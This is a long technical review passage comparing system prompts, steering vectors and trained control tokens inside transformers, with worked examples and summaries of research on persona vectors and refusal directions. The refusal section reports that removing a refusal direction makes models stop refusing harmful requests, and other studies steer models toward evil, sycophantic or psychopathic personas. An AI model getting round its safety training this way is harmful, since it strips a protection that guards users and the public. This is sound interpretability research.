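In general, let hₜ and hₚ be the activations of the two tokens and h the activation at the reading position. W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that turn activations into queries, keys and values, so q = W_Q h. The vector to add to hₜ is

r = w(hₚ − hₜ) + cz, where w = aₚ / (aₜ + aₚ)

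The first part moves the value to the weighted average. The second part corrects the weight. It needs a direction z that satisfies

W_V z = 0 and q·W_K z ≠ 0

In words, moving the token along z must change how much attention it gets from this reading position without changing the content it passes on. If such a direction exists, an exact match exists, with

c = [√d ln((aₜ + aₚ)/aₜ) − w q·W_K(hₚ − hₜ)] / (q·W_K z)

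This condition is easy to meet for one head. An activation usually has thousands of numbers and a head's value has only about a hundred, so the activation can change in many directions without changing the value.

The resulting vector r is much more specialised than an ordinary steering vector. The weights aₜ and aₚ depend on the query, so r is specific to one reading state as well as to one prompt token and one input. A different reading position might give p three times the weight of t instead of an equal weight. The prompted output would then be (1, 2). If the steered token still had the value (1, 2) and twice its original weight, the steered output would still be (1.5, 1), so the two outputs would no longer match.

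Zhu and Zhu show that the same r keeps working if the query changes only at right angles to two vectors, kₚ − kₜ and W_K r. The first condition keeps constant the weight of p relative to t, and the second keeps constant the factor by which steering multiplies the weight of t. For other queries, the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from the set of queries that meet both conditions.

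### Longer prompts and more heads

The construction also works for a prompt of several tokens, and for adding one shared vector at several positions. The steered tokens must together have the same total weight and average value that they and the prompt tokens would have had combined. But the relative weights of all these tokens must stay fixed as the query changes, and each extra token can add another key direction along which the query must not change.

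If an attention head's keys have 128 numbers, one prompt token and one steered token rule out at most two directions. With ten prompt tokens, up to eleven can be ruled out, and with 127 there may be no safe direction left. Many system prompts are longer than that. Steering more positions adds constraints in the same way, so spreading the vector over more tokens need not make the imitation more robust.

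A layer also has many heads, and they all receive the same changed activation. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads in which each head has a suitable vector but no single vector suits both. In another example, the two heads' errors cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so the layer can match even though neither head does. Whether one vector works for a real layer therefore depends on its weights.

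They tested this geometry on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose attention includes normalisation and position information that the theory leaves out. They fitted a vector to match the effect of a four-token prompt at one reading state, then changed the query. The error was very small at first and grew as the query moved away from the matching set. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of steered tokens. These results support the geometry for attention outputs within a layer, but they don't show how similar the finished answers would be.

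### Intervening on attention itself

Another way to imitate a prompt is to reproduce its contribution to attention, where its effect first appears. Kang, Liu and colleagues take this approach in *Prompt-Activation Duality* (2026). Zhu and Zhu describe their interventions as following a prompt's contributions to attention. In the notation used here, the quantity to imitate is λ(v − o), which changes from position to position. An intervention that tracks this quantity could in principle avoid the main error of a constant vector.

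*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) uses the term "attention steering" for a different method, which makes a model focus on chosen tokens already in the prompt. This method raises λ for existing text, so it needs an instruction in the prompt. A vector added to the residual stream after attention can work without an instruction, and it leaves λ unchanged in that layer. Some earlier attention-steering methods are slow because they edit the full table of attention weights, which commonly used fast attention software never stores.

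### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a prompt's effect is also equivalent to a change in the model's weights. Let o be a layer's attention output without the context, o + δ its output with the context, and W the first matrix of the feedforward network that follows. They look for an update ΔW that makes the network respond to o as it would have responded to o + δ:

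(W + ΔW)o = W(o + δ)

The smallest update that does this, provided o is not zero, is

ΔW = (Wδ)oᵀ / ‖o‖²

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of a single vector, Wδ. In the running example, o = (2, 0) and δ = (−0.5, 1). If W leaves its input unchanged, ΔW has the rows (−0.25, 0) and (0.5, 0), and W + ΔW turns (2, 0) into (1.5, 1).

The same update leaves an output of (0, 2) unchanged, whereas the added token would have moved it to (0, 2.5) at a share of 0.25. The context therefore corresponds to a different update at each token rather than to one fine-tuned model, and the computer never calculates these updates. Dherin and colleagues also try to approximate them with one fixed "thought patch" to compress prompts.

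In real transformers, the result is closer to steering. The residual stream carries the attention output past the feedforward network as well as through it, and a change to W cannot alter the part that goes past. The full formula therefore combines a low-rank weight update with an added vector. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to the steering vectors of Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues. But this vector, too, is specific to the token and context, whereas a function vector is an average that works in new prompts.

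The equivalence holds for any text and any weights, including those of an untrained network. An untrained network does not follow instructions, so the equivalence cannot explain why a trained one does. Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context one token at a time resembles gradient descent, the usual training procedure, but they note that any sequence of additive updates can be written that way. In a simplified model with specially chosen weights, they do recover a real step of gradient descent on a prediction task.

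### From one layer to a whole answer

None of these results shows that a reusable steering vector can replace a prompt throughout a model. Zhu and Zhu hold the surrounding activations fixed, but in a real run, a change in one layer alters the queries, keys and values of the next. The prompt's tokens also contribute again in that next layer. *Steer Like the LLM* concludes that steering at a single layer can fully replicate a prompt only if the prompt has no further effect in later layers. Steering at every layer would avoid this requirement, but the assumptions it needs are unlikely to hold in every layer, and errors in one layer can affect later ones.

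Zhu and Zhu's comparison also runs the prompted and steered models on the same continuation. When the two models generate text freely, they may produce different words, and from then on they process different text. A small error in one head might change the first word or leave every word unchanged, and the bounds on attention error are not enough to determine which.

### Steering only the first few tokens

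A prompt comes at the start of the context but can shape an answer hundreds of words later. Zhu and Zhu therefore tried applying an ordinary steering vector only at the last prompt token, or only at that token and the next four. They call this Prefix Steering, though it does not train a prefix.

The experiments use difference-in-means vectors rather than the specialised vectors of the theorem. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds of vector pointed in partly similar directions for a safety prompt, which connects the experiments to the theorem but does not test it. The experiments are evidence about how long steering needs to last, independently of the theorem.

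The experiments covered five tasks and four models: Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Three tasks concerned content or tone: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment and politeness. The other two set the format of the final answer to a mathematics problem, inside a box or in plain text. For each task, the experiments compared short steering, steering at every generated token, a written system prompt and no control. They measured both the target behaviour and the model's accuracy on general knowledge or mathematics questions.

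Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, while preserving more of the model's ability. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, but preserved less ability. Continuous steering achieved the strongest control in some settings. On OLMo 3 7B, the researchers also tried schedules that weaken the steering gradually or adjust it to the model's current state, but none was consistently better on both control and ability.

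A stronger push can partly make up for a shorter one. At the level of a single head, if attention weights barely change, adding a vector at one position with strength β has about the same effect as adding it at a set of positions with strength α when

β = α × (total attention weight of the set) / (attention weight of the one position)

If two positions have attention shares of 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first would take four times the strength needed when steering both. In OLMo 3 7B, calculating the strength this way gave the closest match to the attention output of steering 128 positions. It does not give the best strength for behaviour, because closely matching continuous steering may also reproduce the harm it does to the model's abilities.

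Prompting performed well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so the plain-text instruction has to counteract that tendency. The contrast between the two formats fits this explanation, though they did not test for the tendency directly.

The set-up may have favoured steering in these comparisons. Each system prompt was a fixed sentence or so, such as "Respond politely and respectfully." The researchers tuned the vectors by searching nine layers and several strengths on 50 held-out examples, and kept the combination that gave the most control while retaining at least 80% of the model's ability. A similar search over prompt wordings might have changed the result. The strengths tested for simple addition were ten times apart (0.01, 0.1,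 1 and 10 times the typical activation length), so the best setting for continuous steering may have fallen between two of them.

The formatting tasks are the best test of how long the effect of steering lasts, because the model has to work through a problem before it reaches the line being tested. Steering at the start still affected that line. Later positions may attend to the altered keys and values at the steered positions, much as they would attend to a prompt. Steering could also change the first few words, which then guide the rest as ordinary text. For example, a response that opens with "Sorry" will probably go on to refuse even if nothing else in the model has changed.

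Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not separate these two routes. A further test could give the unsteered model the steered model's opening words and let it continue. If the behaviour persisted, the text alone would be enough to sustain it. If it disappeared, the altered activations would have to be contributing, and short steering would resemble a prompt in its mechanism as well as its timing.

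## Do prompts and steering change the same internal representations?

If a steering vector captures what a system prompt does inside a model, the prompt should move the model's activations along that vector, and cancelling this movement should weaken the prompt's effect on behaviour. Most of the evidence is about the first prediction, and much of it comes from prompts that give a model a personality.

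### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing with whatever they say). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, with an automatic method for making them. A language model writes five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and a set of questions. The target model answers the questions under each instruction, and a judge model scores the answers. The persona vector is the mean activation over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses that show its opposite. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies much the same method to 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic".

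Projecting an activation onto a persona vector shows how far a new system prompt has moved the model along it:

score = a·b / ‖b‖

Here a is the activation at the last token of the system prompt and b is the persona vector. If b is (2, 0) and a is (3, 1), the score is 3. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) computed this score for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, five for each level of the trait from 1 to 5, and fitted a straight line between level and score. The line accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination (making things up).

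The vectors came from response tokens, but the scores were measured at the end of the system prompt, before the model had read a question. A prompt can therefore move activations towards a trait before the answer begins.

The figures are probably somewhat high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average fit on these same prompts. The score also depends on more than the trait, since shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones with equivalent content, and only complete, punctuated sentences gave stable scores. A more serious limit is that the straight-line fit relates the score to the trait level requested in the prompt, not to the level in Llama's answers, which may show little empathy even when the prompt requests it. Karny and colleagues compared 80 users' predictions about their chatbots with these scores and concluded that users misjudged 11 of 15 traits. That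 conclusion depends on the scores matching the chatbots' behaviour, which the fit does not test.

The scores also can't show whether the prompt produces the trait through this movement. To test that, an experimenter would have to subtract the movement from a prompted run and see whether the trait faded.

### The prompt's effect at each token

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measure everything the prompt changes, without choosing a direction in advance. They first let the model write a response with the steering prompt. They then run the model over that same response twice, with and without the prompt, and subtract the activations at each response token *i*:

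Δᵢ = (activation with the prompt) − (activation without the prompt)

They call this difference the prompt's intervention. Both runs contain the same response, so the difference comes from the prompt and not from the response's wording.

A constant steering vector could reproduce the prompt's effect exactly only if Δᵢ were the same at every token, but its length varied widely. In Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. The effect was consistently stronger at the ends of sentences and where the response could become more or less sycophantic. Other models and traits showed similar variation. One would expect this from the arithmetic of a single attention head, since an added token's share of attention changes from position to position.

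Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how much each layer adds to the effect. In all three of their models, some layers added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, while others added something at many positions. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer used for single-layer steering was the last one with a large contribution or the one right after it. This suggests that a vector works best where the prompt has nearly finished changing the activations. However, Heyman and Vandeputte had to set the steering layer themselves for one model, so only six of the nine comparisons use layers that Chen and colleagues had found by testing.

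### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a steering method that imitates the prompt, which they call prompt steering replacement. It keeps a fixed direction z but reads the strength from the current activation h:

h ← h + α × max(0, w·h + c) × z

The list of numbers w and the constant c determine which activations the method steers, and α sets the overall strength. Suppose w = (1, 0), c = −2, z = (0, 1) and α = 1. An activation of (1, 3) gives w·h + c = −1, so the strength is 0 and the activation stays the same. An activation of (5, 3) gives a strength of 3 and becomes (5, 6).

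The main version learns z, w and c by minimising the squared difference between the imitated activations and the prompted ones. The training data included only responses that a judge rated as coherent and showing the trait. One variant steers at a single layer, and another steers at every layer, with a separate direction and strength function for each.

To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted α until each method's average coherence matched that of the prompt. A stronger push usually produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so without this step the most damaging method could look the best. These are the average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), out of 100:

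| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Imitation, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Imitation, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Difference in means, the usual way of making persona vectors, did much worse than the prompt. On Qwen, its score rose from 34.8 to 74.8 when the researchers let coherence fall to 80, so the vector could produce the traits but made the text less coherent than the prompt did.

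Varying the steering strength from token to token raised scores by 9 to 25 points with steering at one layer. It made much less difference with steering at every layer, and in the smallest model constant vectors scored higher. A steering method can therefore match the prompt's scores without varying its strength from token to token. One likely reason is that later layers turn constant steering into an effect that varies between tokens.

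The imitation could score higher than the prompt on Qwen (83.9 compared with 71.6) because its training examples left out the prompt's failures. An exact copy of the prompt's effect would only have matched the prompt's score.

The approach also worked for a wider range of topics. On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, the all-layer imitation scored 0.871 for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.731 for prompting. For another 500 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075 for prompting. The gains came from responses that expressed the concept more strongly. In the smaller model, responses also became less relevant to the user's request, falling from 1.76 to 1.43 on relevance. A stronger model wrote the training responses for these tests, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well the method copies Gemma's own response to a prompt.

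### Similar activations from dissimilar vectors

To compare activations as well as scores, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's changes were from the prompt's:

relative error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(method)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖

A perfect copy of the prompt's change has an error of 0, and making no change has an error of 1. If the prompt changes an activation by (4, 0) and the method changes it by (3, 0), the error is 0.25. If the method changes it by (0, 3), the error is 1.25, which is worse than making no change.

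For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the error between the all-layer imitation and the prompt was smaller from layer 10 onwards than the error between different instructions for sycophancy. Other traits and models showed similar trends.

Part of this result may come from averaging. The training data used five instructions per trait, and an average of several prompts is usually closer to each of them than they are to one another. If two prompts change an activation by (4, 1) and (4, −1), a method that always adds (4, 0) is 1 away from each, while the prompts are 2 apart. So the imitation may not have reproduced any one instruction especially well, but may have captured what the five have in common, which is the part that matters for whether prompts and steering share a representation.

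In the middle layers of the same model, the constant vectors and the imitation both produced activations close to the prompt's, even though the learned vectors they added had low cosine similarity with each other. This is possible because each layer adds to a running total. For example, one method could add (4, 0) at the first layer and (0, 2) at the second, while the other adds (0, 2) and then (4, 0). The two methods' vectors are at right angles in each layer, but both add up to (4, 2) after the second.

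Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that when training adjusts all the layers together, the vector at one layer may not show what the prompt does there. To find out what the prompt does at a given layer, they recommend replacing one layer at a time in an otherwise prompted run. The same caution applies to any argument that two methods work differently because their vectors point in different directions.

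Steering at a single layer instead raised the error above 1 at that layer, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than they would have been without steering. In later layers, the error fell below 1, and the strength of the effect began to vary across tokens much as the prompt's did, even though the vector was constant. Later layers evidently turned an unnatural change in the activations into one more like the effect of a prompt.

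This convergence could mean that both methods act through the same downstream mechanism. But Heyman and Vandeputte's examples are from layer 26 of a 28-layer model, where some similarity is unavoidable if two runs favour the same next words. Convergence in the middle layers would be better evidence.

### Where one direction is not enough

The imitation worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or putting a title at the top. Heyman and Vandeputte found that training barely reduced the difference from the prompted activations for several types of instruction. They infer that one direction per layer cannot represent what the prompt does in these cases.

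A single direction can't represent some instruction types, because their instructions include a number or phrase that varies. "Include two sections" and "Include three sections" need different effects, but the method learned only one direction for the whole type. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore also reported results without the five types that take such details. They compared two versions of the all-layer imitation, one trained to match the prompted activations and the other trained only to make the successful responses likely.

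| Model | Prompt | Trained to match activations | Trained to match responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 67.6% | 58.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.8% | 65.9% | 77.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.4% | 61.0% | 68.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.4% | 78.7% | 78.1% |

The figures are the share of responses that followed the instruction. In three of the four models, the version trained on responses followed instructions more often than the prompted model, with coherence at least as high. The version trained on activations followed them less often than the prompted model in all four. For these instructions, steering often worked better when it did not have to reproduce the prompt's internal effects. A vector trained on responses can therefore control a format well but reveal little about how the model follows the written instruction.

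Prompting and steering also worked better together. When the prompt included all the format instructions, adding the single-layer imitation trained on responses raised Phi-3's score from 72.5% to 89.8%, and the other three models improved too. The scores don't show whether the vector supplied something the prompt lacked or pushed the same internal state further.

### Steering strength and examples on one scale

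In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) treat the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should behave in a particular way or that it should not, and ask how prompts and steering change the odds. The "belief" in the title is the probability of the behaviour.

Their prompts contained examples instead of instructions. Each prompt gave up to 128 questions, such as whether the model would say "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want", with the answers that a certain persona would give. The personas included psychopathy, narcissism and the view that life has no meaning. The researchers also added a difference-in-means vector for the persona at various strengths, and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

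The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so they are 0 when the two are equally likely. In Bayesian reasoning, the log odds after seeing evidence are the starting log odds plus a term for the evidence. The model that Bigelow and colleagues propose has this form:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log odds without steering or examples, and a is the amount each unit of steering adds. γ scales the effect of the examples, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the starting odds and examples as evidence.

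Suppose a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula becomes

log odds = 2m − 4 + √N

Without steering, the probability of the persona's answer reaches 50% at 16 examples and is higher with more. A steering strength of 1 lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% to 4, and a strength of −1 raises it to 36. With 25 examples, the probability is 27% at a strength of −1, 73% with no steering, and 95% at a strength of 1. Small changes in the number of examples or the steering strength can therefore have large effects when the probability is near 50%.

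The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear probe can read the log odds from an activation h, the log odds equal w·h plus a constant, where w is a list of weights. Adding m times a direction d to h then changes the log odds by m(w·d) for every input. Hewitt's vectors steered for different tasks at different strengths, so this need not hold for every direction or at every strength.

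To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted its four constants to part of the data for each persona and predicted the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples would give the behaviour a 50% probability at each steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97. The results were similar for personas that the model adopted more readily, and for a task in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

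The correlation is impressive for such a simple formula, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data came from different steering strengths for the same persona, so the formula mostly had to interpolate along smooth curves and did not have to predict a new persona. The researchers fitted it to probabilities averaged over many contexts and note that it describes averages better than individual cases. It holds only for certain steering strengths (−3 to 3 for some personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for others). In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

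The experiments also did not test system prompts. An instruction such as "You are a narcissist" is not a set of examples, so N, the number of examples, is undefined for it. A natural extension would be to replace the last term with a constant for each instruction and check whether steering still shifts the log odds by the same amount, but the published correlation is not evidence that it would.

### Why adding up is not enough

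Bigelow and colleagues suggest, based on their results, that prompting and steering share a mechanism. The formula shows that the two controls trade off against each other predictably, but two separate mechanisms could produce the same formula because of how a transformer selects each word.

The model scores each word by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that word. Leaving out the normalisation step just before this, the log odds of "Yes" over "No" are

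(u_yes − u_no)·h

where h is the final activation and u_yes and u_no are the vectors for the two words. The final activation is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have added. If the examples act through one group of attention heads and raise the log odds by 3, and steering acts through another group and raises them by 2, the total rises by 5, although the two groups share nothing before the final sum.

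The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not work. Steering must therefore affect how the model responds to a statement's content. The examples must too, but they could do so in a different place in the model.

If prompting and steering both turned on the same internal switch, the second would add little once the first had turned it on. Additive effects are therefore evidence against some kinds of shared state, but other kinds remain possible.

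Another experiment by Bigelow and colleagues does not fit easily with the idea that prompts and steering simply move activations along one shared direction. They made steering vectors from prompts with several examples and rescaled them to the same length as vectors made from a single question. If each added example moved the activation further along one direction, the new vectors should have pointed along it at least as accurately, and so had at least as strong an effect. Their effect was weaker, and the researchers do not know why. The extra examples may have introduced unrelated differences that did not cancel in the average.

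Yang and colleagues tested instructions and examples by patching the outputs of lexical task heads, but they did not include steering vectors. An equivalent test for steering vectors would track the activation along the persona vector as the number of examples grows, then hold that activation at its starting value. If the persona's answer stopped becoming more likely, the examples would be acting through the same direction as the vector.

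### Can a prompt produce a steered activation?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt would put the model in the state that steering produces.

The number of possible prompts is finite if their length has a limit, and countable even if it does not. Each prompt gives one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can reach are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points would have to land exactly on another. The proof that this almost never happens has three steps:

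1. Take the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. In a transformer with suitably smooth components, this distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero.
3. Construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. The function is then not zero everywhere, so for randomly initialised weights an exact match has probability zero.

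Earlier work had shown that ordinary training preserves this kind of property. Mishra and colleagues cover both random vectors and difference-in-means vectors, whose values depend on the same weights. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to make the activations match at one position, the activations will almost surely differ at the next.

However, an exact match is a very strict requirement. Suppose an activation is a single number and prompts can reach every multiple of 0.001. Steering from 0 to √2 lands on a number that no prompt can reach, but a prompt can get within 0.0005 of it. The theorem does not establish how large the gap is in a real model, which Mishra and colleagues leave for later work. The proof also treats activations as exact numbers, while computers round them.

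The same standard would separate any two prompts. Mishra and colleagues build on an earlier result that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. "Answer briefly" and "Keep your answer short" therefore almost surely put a model in different states, but few people would conclude that they work by different mechanisms. The theorem does not rule out that prompts and steering change a common part of the state.

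Their experiments give some idea of the distances in three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. At each position in a prompt, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find the one whose activation was closest to the target activation. This search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but it found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. The closest tokens mostly spelled out the original prompt again. However, the search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it could not have found the original question with an instruction in front of it.

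A second experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of steered answers before the question. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to behave like the steered model, but its activations had moved further from the steered model's. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour by different means. They dispute the equivalence that Bigelow and colleagues propose, at least for the model's internal states.

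Total distance is a crude measure here because 64 examples change many things besides the behaviour. Suppose the plain activation is (0, 0), the steered activation is (2, 0), and the examples produce (2, 5). The examples increase the distance to the steered activation from 2 to 5, even though they match it exactly in the first coordinate, the only one that steering changed. To rule this out, the experiment would need to measure movement along the steering vector separately from movement in other directions.

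The results of Mishra and colleagues and of Bigelow and colleagues are compatible because many different activations can give the same log odds. A formula for behaviour can therefore be accurate even if prompts and steering never produce the same activation. In one of Mishra and colleagues' smaller tests, the prompt contained a steered answer and an instruction to copy it. The model copied the answer word for word, but its activations still did not match those produced by steering.

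Text can also reproduce a steering vector's effect on behaviour without exactly reproducing the model's internal state. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) found input text that makes a model behave almost exactly as it does when steered with a vector for answering in German.

### The missing comparison with control tokens

These studies compare instructions or examples with steering. A literature search found no study that measures how far a trained control token moves activations along a steering vector for the same behaviour, or that removes this movement to see whether the token still works. Radevski and colleagues come closest, but they compared tokens, instructions and steering vectors only by their outputs. Zhu, Liu and colleagues measured activations for reasoning markers but not for a matching written instruction.

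The results for prompts may not carry over to control tokens. Mishra and colleagues' proof depends on prompts being made of words from a fixed vocabulary, so, as they acknowledge, it does not cover trained embeddings, which can take any value. In preliminary tests, they failed to imitate a steered response by training between 1 and 15 extra positions, but this is weak evidence about control tokens trained on tens of thousands of examples.

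Existing methods could fill the gap. An experimenter could train a control token to imitate a persona instruction, then run the model over the same set of responses with the token, the instruction, the persona vector and none of them. If all three shifted the middle-layer activations along a common direction, the experimenter could have the model write new responses while holding its activations along that direction at their unmodified value, with a random direction as a control. If the trait then faded under the instruction and the vector but persisted under the token, the token would be producing the same behaviour through a different mechanism. Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient first model because two groups, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Bigelow and colleagues, have already steered it towards personas.

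## Refusal under all three methods

Developers have used trained tokens, written instructions and steering vectors to control when a model refuses, though mostly in separate studies. A model may refuse, for example, because the request is dangerous, the question is incomplete, or it has been instructed to refuse everything. These causes could all lead to refusal through the same internal state, or each could do so through a different mechanism.

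### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues introduced refusal tokens in December 2024. During fine-tuning, they put one marker at the start of each example refusal and another at the start of each ordinary answer. The trained model generates one of these markers before its response. A developer can make the model refuse more or less often by adjusting the refusal marker's probability, without further training.

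Suppose the "refuse" marker has a probability of 0.9 for a request for malware, 0.3 for "How do I kill a Python process?" and 0.1 for a question about baking. If the model always takes the likelier marker, it refuses only the first request. If the developer lets the model refuse whenever the probability exceeds 0.25, it refuses the first two. Adding ln 3 to the refuse marker's score has the same effect, because it triples the odds of refusal for every request:

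new odds = 3 × old odds

The probability for the Python question rises from 0.3 to 0.56, and the probability for the baking question rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

Lowering the threshold on the refusal token's probability can only add refusals, so the model refuses more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Training limits how good this trade-off can be. If a harmless request has a higher refusal probability than a harmful one, no single threshold will answer the first and refuse the second. Using a different token for each kind of refusal helps a little, because the developer can be strict about one category and lenient about another.

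A refusal token differs from the control tokens that developers place in the input because the model generates it. Its probability therefore reflects the model's decision about whether to refuse, like the probability of the warning token in *Safety Pretraining*. Once the token is in the text, it also influences the rest of the response, because the model attends to it when generating later tokens. Forcing the token tests only this influence on later text, so the model may write a refusal even though its earlier computation favoured an answer.

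In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama 3 8B trained to write a different token for each kind of refusal, and computed a steering vector for each kind from the model's activations. They used a small linear probe to determine, for each request, whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. The steered model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. A fixed vector pushes all requests the same way, so much of the improvement probably comes from the probe. In a second version, a learned function of the activation combined the vectors, and it worked in other models with the same architecture without retraining.

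These results link tokens to directions, but they don't show that the tokens cause refusal through those directions. The project's code appends the category tokens to the text and records the activation at the final token. Different tokens at that position produce different activations even if they don't affect behaviour, so some separation between the categories is guaranteed.

### The refusal direction

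Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a refusal direction without training any tokens. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they took activations near the end of the prompt and subtracted the mean for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones.

When they added the direction at one layer, the models refused harmless instructions too. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding a vector can therefore be enough to cause refusal, and the refusals that safety training produces depend heavily on the same direction. In Zhu and Zhu's experiments, steering only the first few tokens often kept much of this control.

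The two groups of instructions differ in how harmful they are as well as in whether the model refuses them, so the direction could represent the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

### Many directions with similar effects

Later studies found that many different directions can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by gradient descent. Adding a direction had to make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests while barely changing its responses to harmless ones.

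They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone is the set of all combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline was slower in larger Qwen models.

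A cone of refusal directions does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms, since all the directions might affect the same later computation. Finding perpendicular directions doesn't show this either, because a later layer can use information from one to write along the other. When the researchers removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations also moved less along the other in later layers.

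Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to passing. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together weakened refusal further, which suggests that they capture different parts of the mechanism. Gradient descent can find directions that a model never uses, but optimised input text made of ordinary tokens could change how strongly the activations expressed one of these refusal directions.

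In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built a direction from each of 11 categories of request that a model might decline. Some were unsafe, such as requests for help with a crime. Others were incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or questions that treated it as a person. One category contained harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for any two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

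These directions had much the same effect when the researchers added them. The test set had 100 prompts the model should refuse and 100 it should answer. By design, the unsteered models refused half of each group.

| Source of the direction | Gemma: proper refusals | Gemma: excessive refusals | Qwen: proper refusals | Qwen: excessive refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
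| Help with crime | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Tasks beyond the model's abilities | 98% | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% | 94% | 50% | 47% |

Steering increased both proper and excessive refusals, so overall accuracy stayed near 50%. At these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so almost any effective direction would look the same. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and found the same trade-off, with directions from the non-safety categories taking effect more gradually. In Qwen, however, the direction from incomplete questions barely changed the refusal rate.

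The style of refusal did differ. Directions from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar pattern with two directions, one from questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer and one from unsafe requests. Adding either direction generally raised the refusal rate, most strongly in Llama, but the stated reason for refusing depended on which was added.

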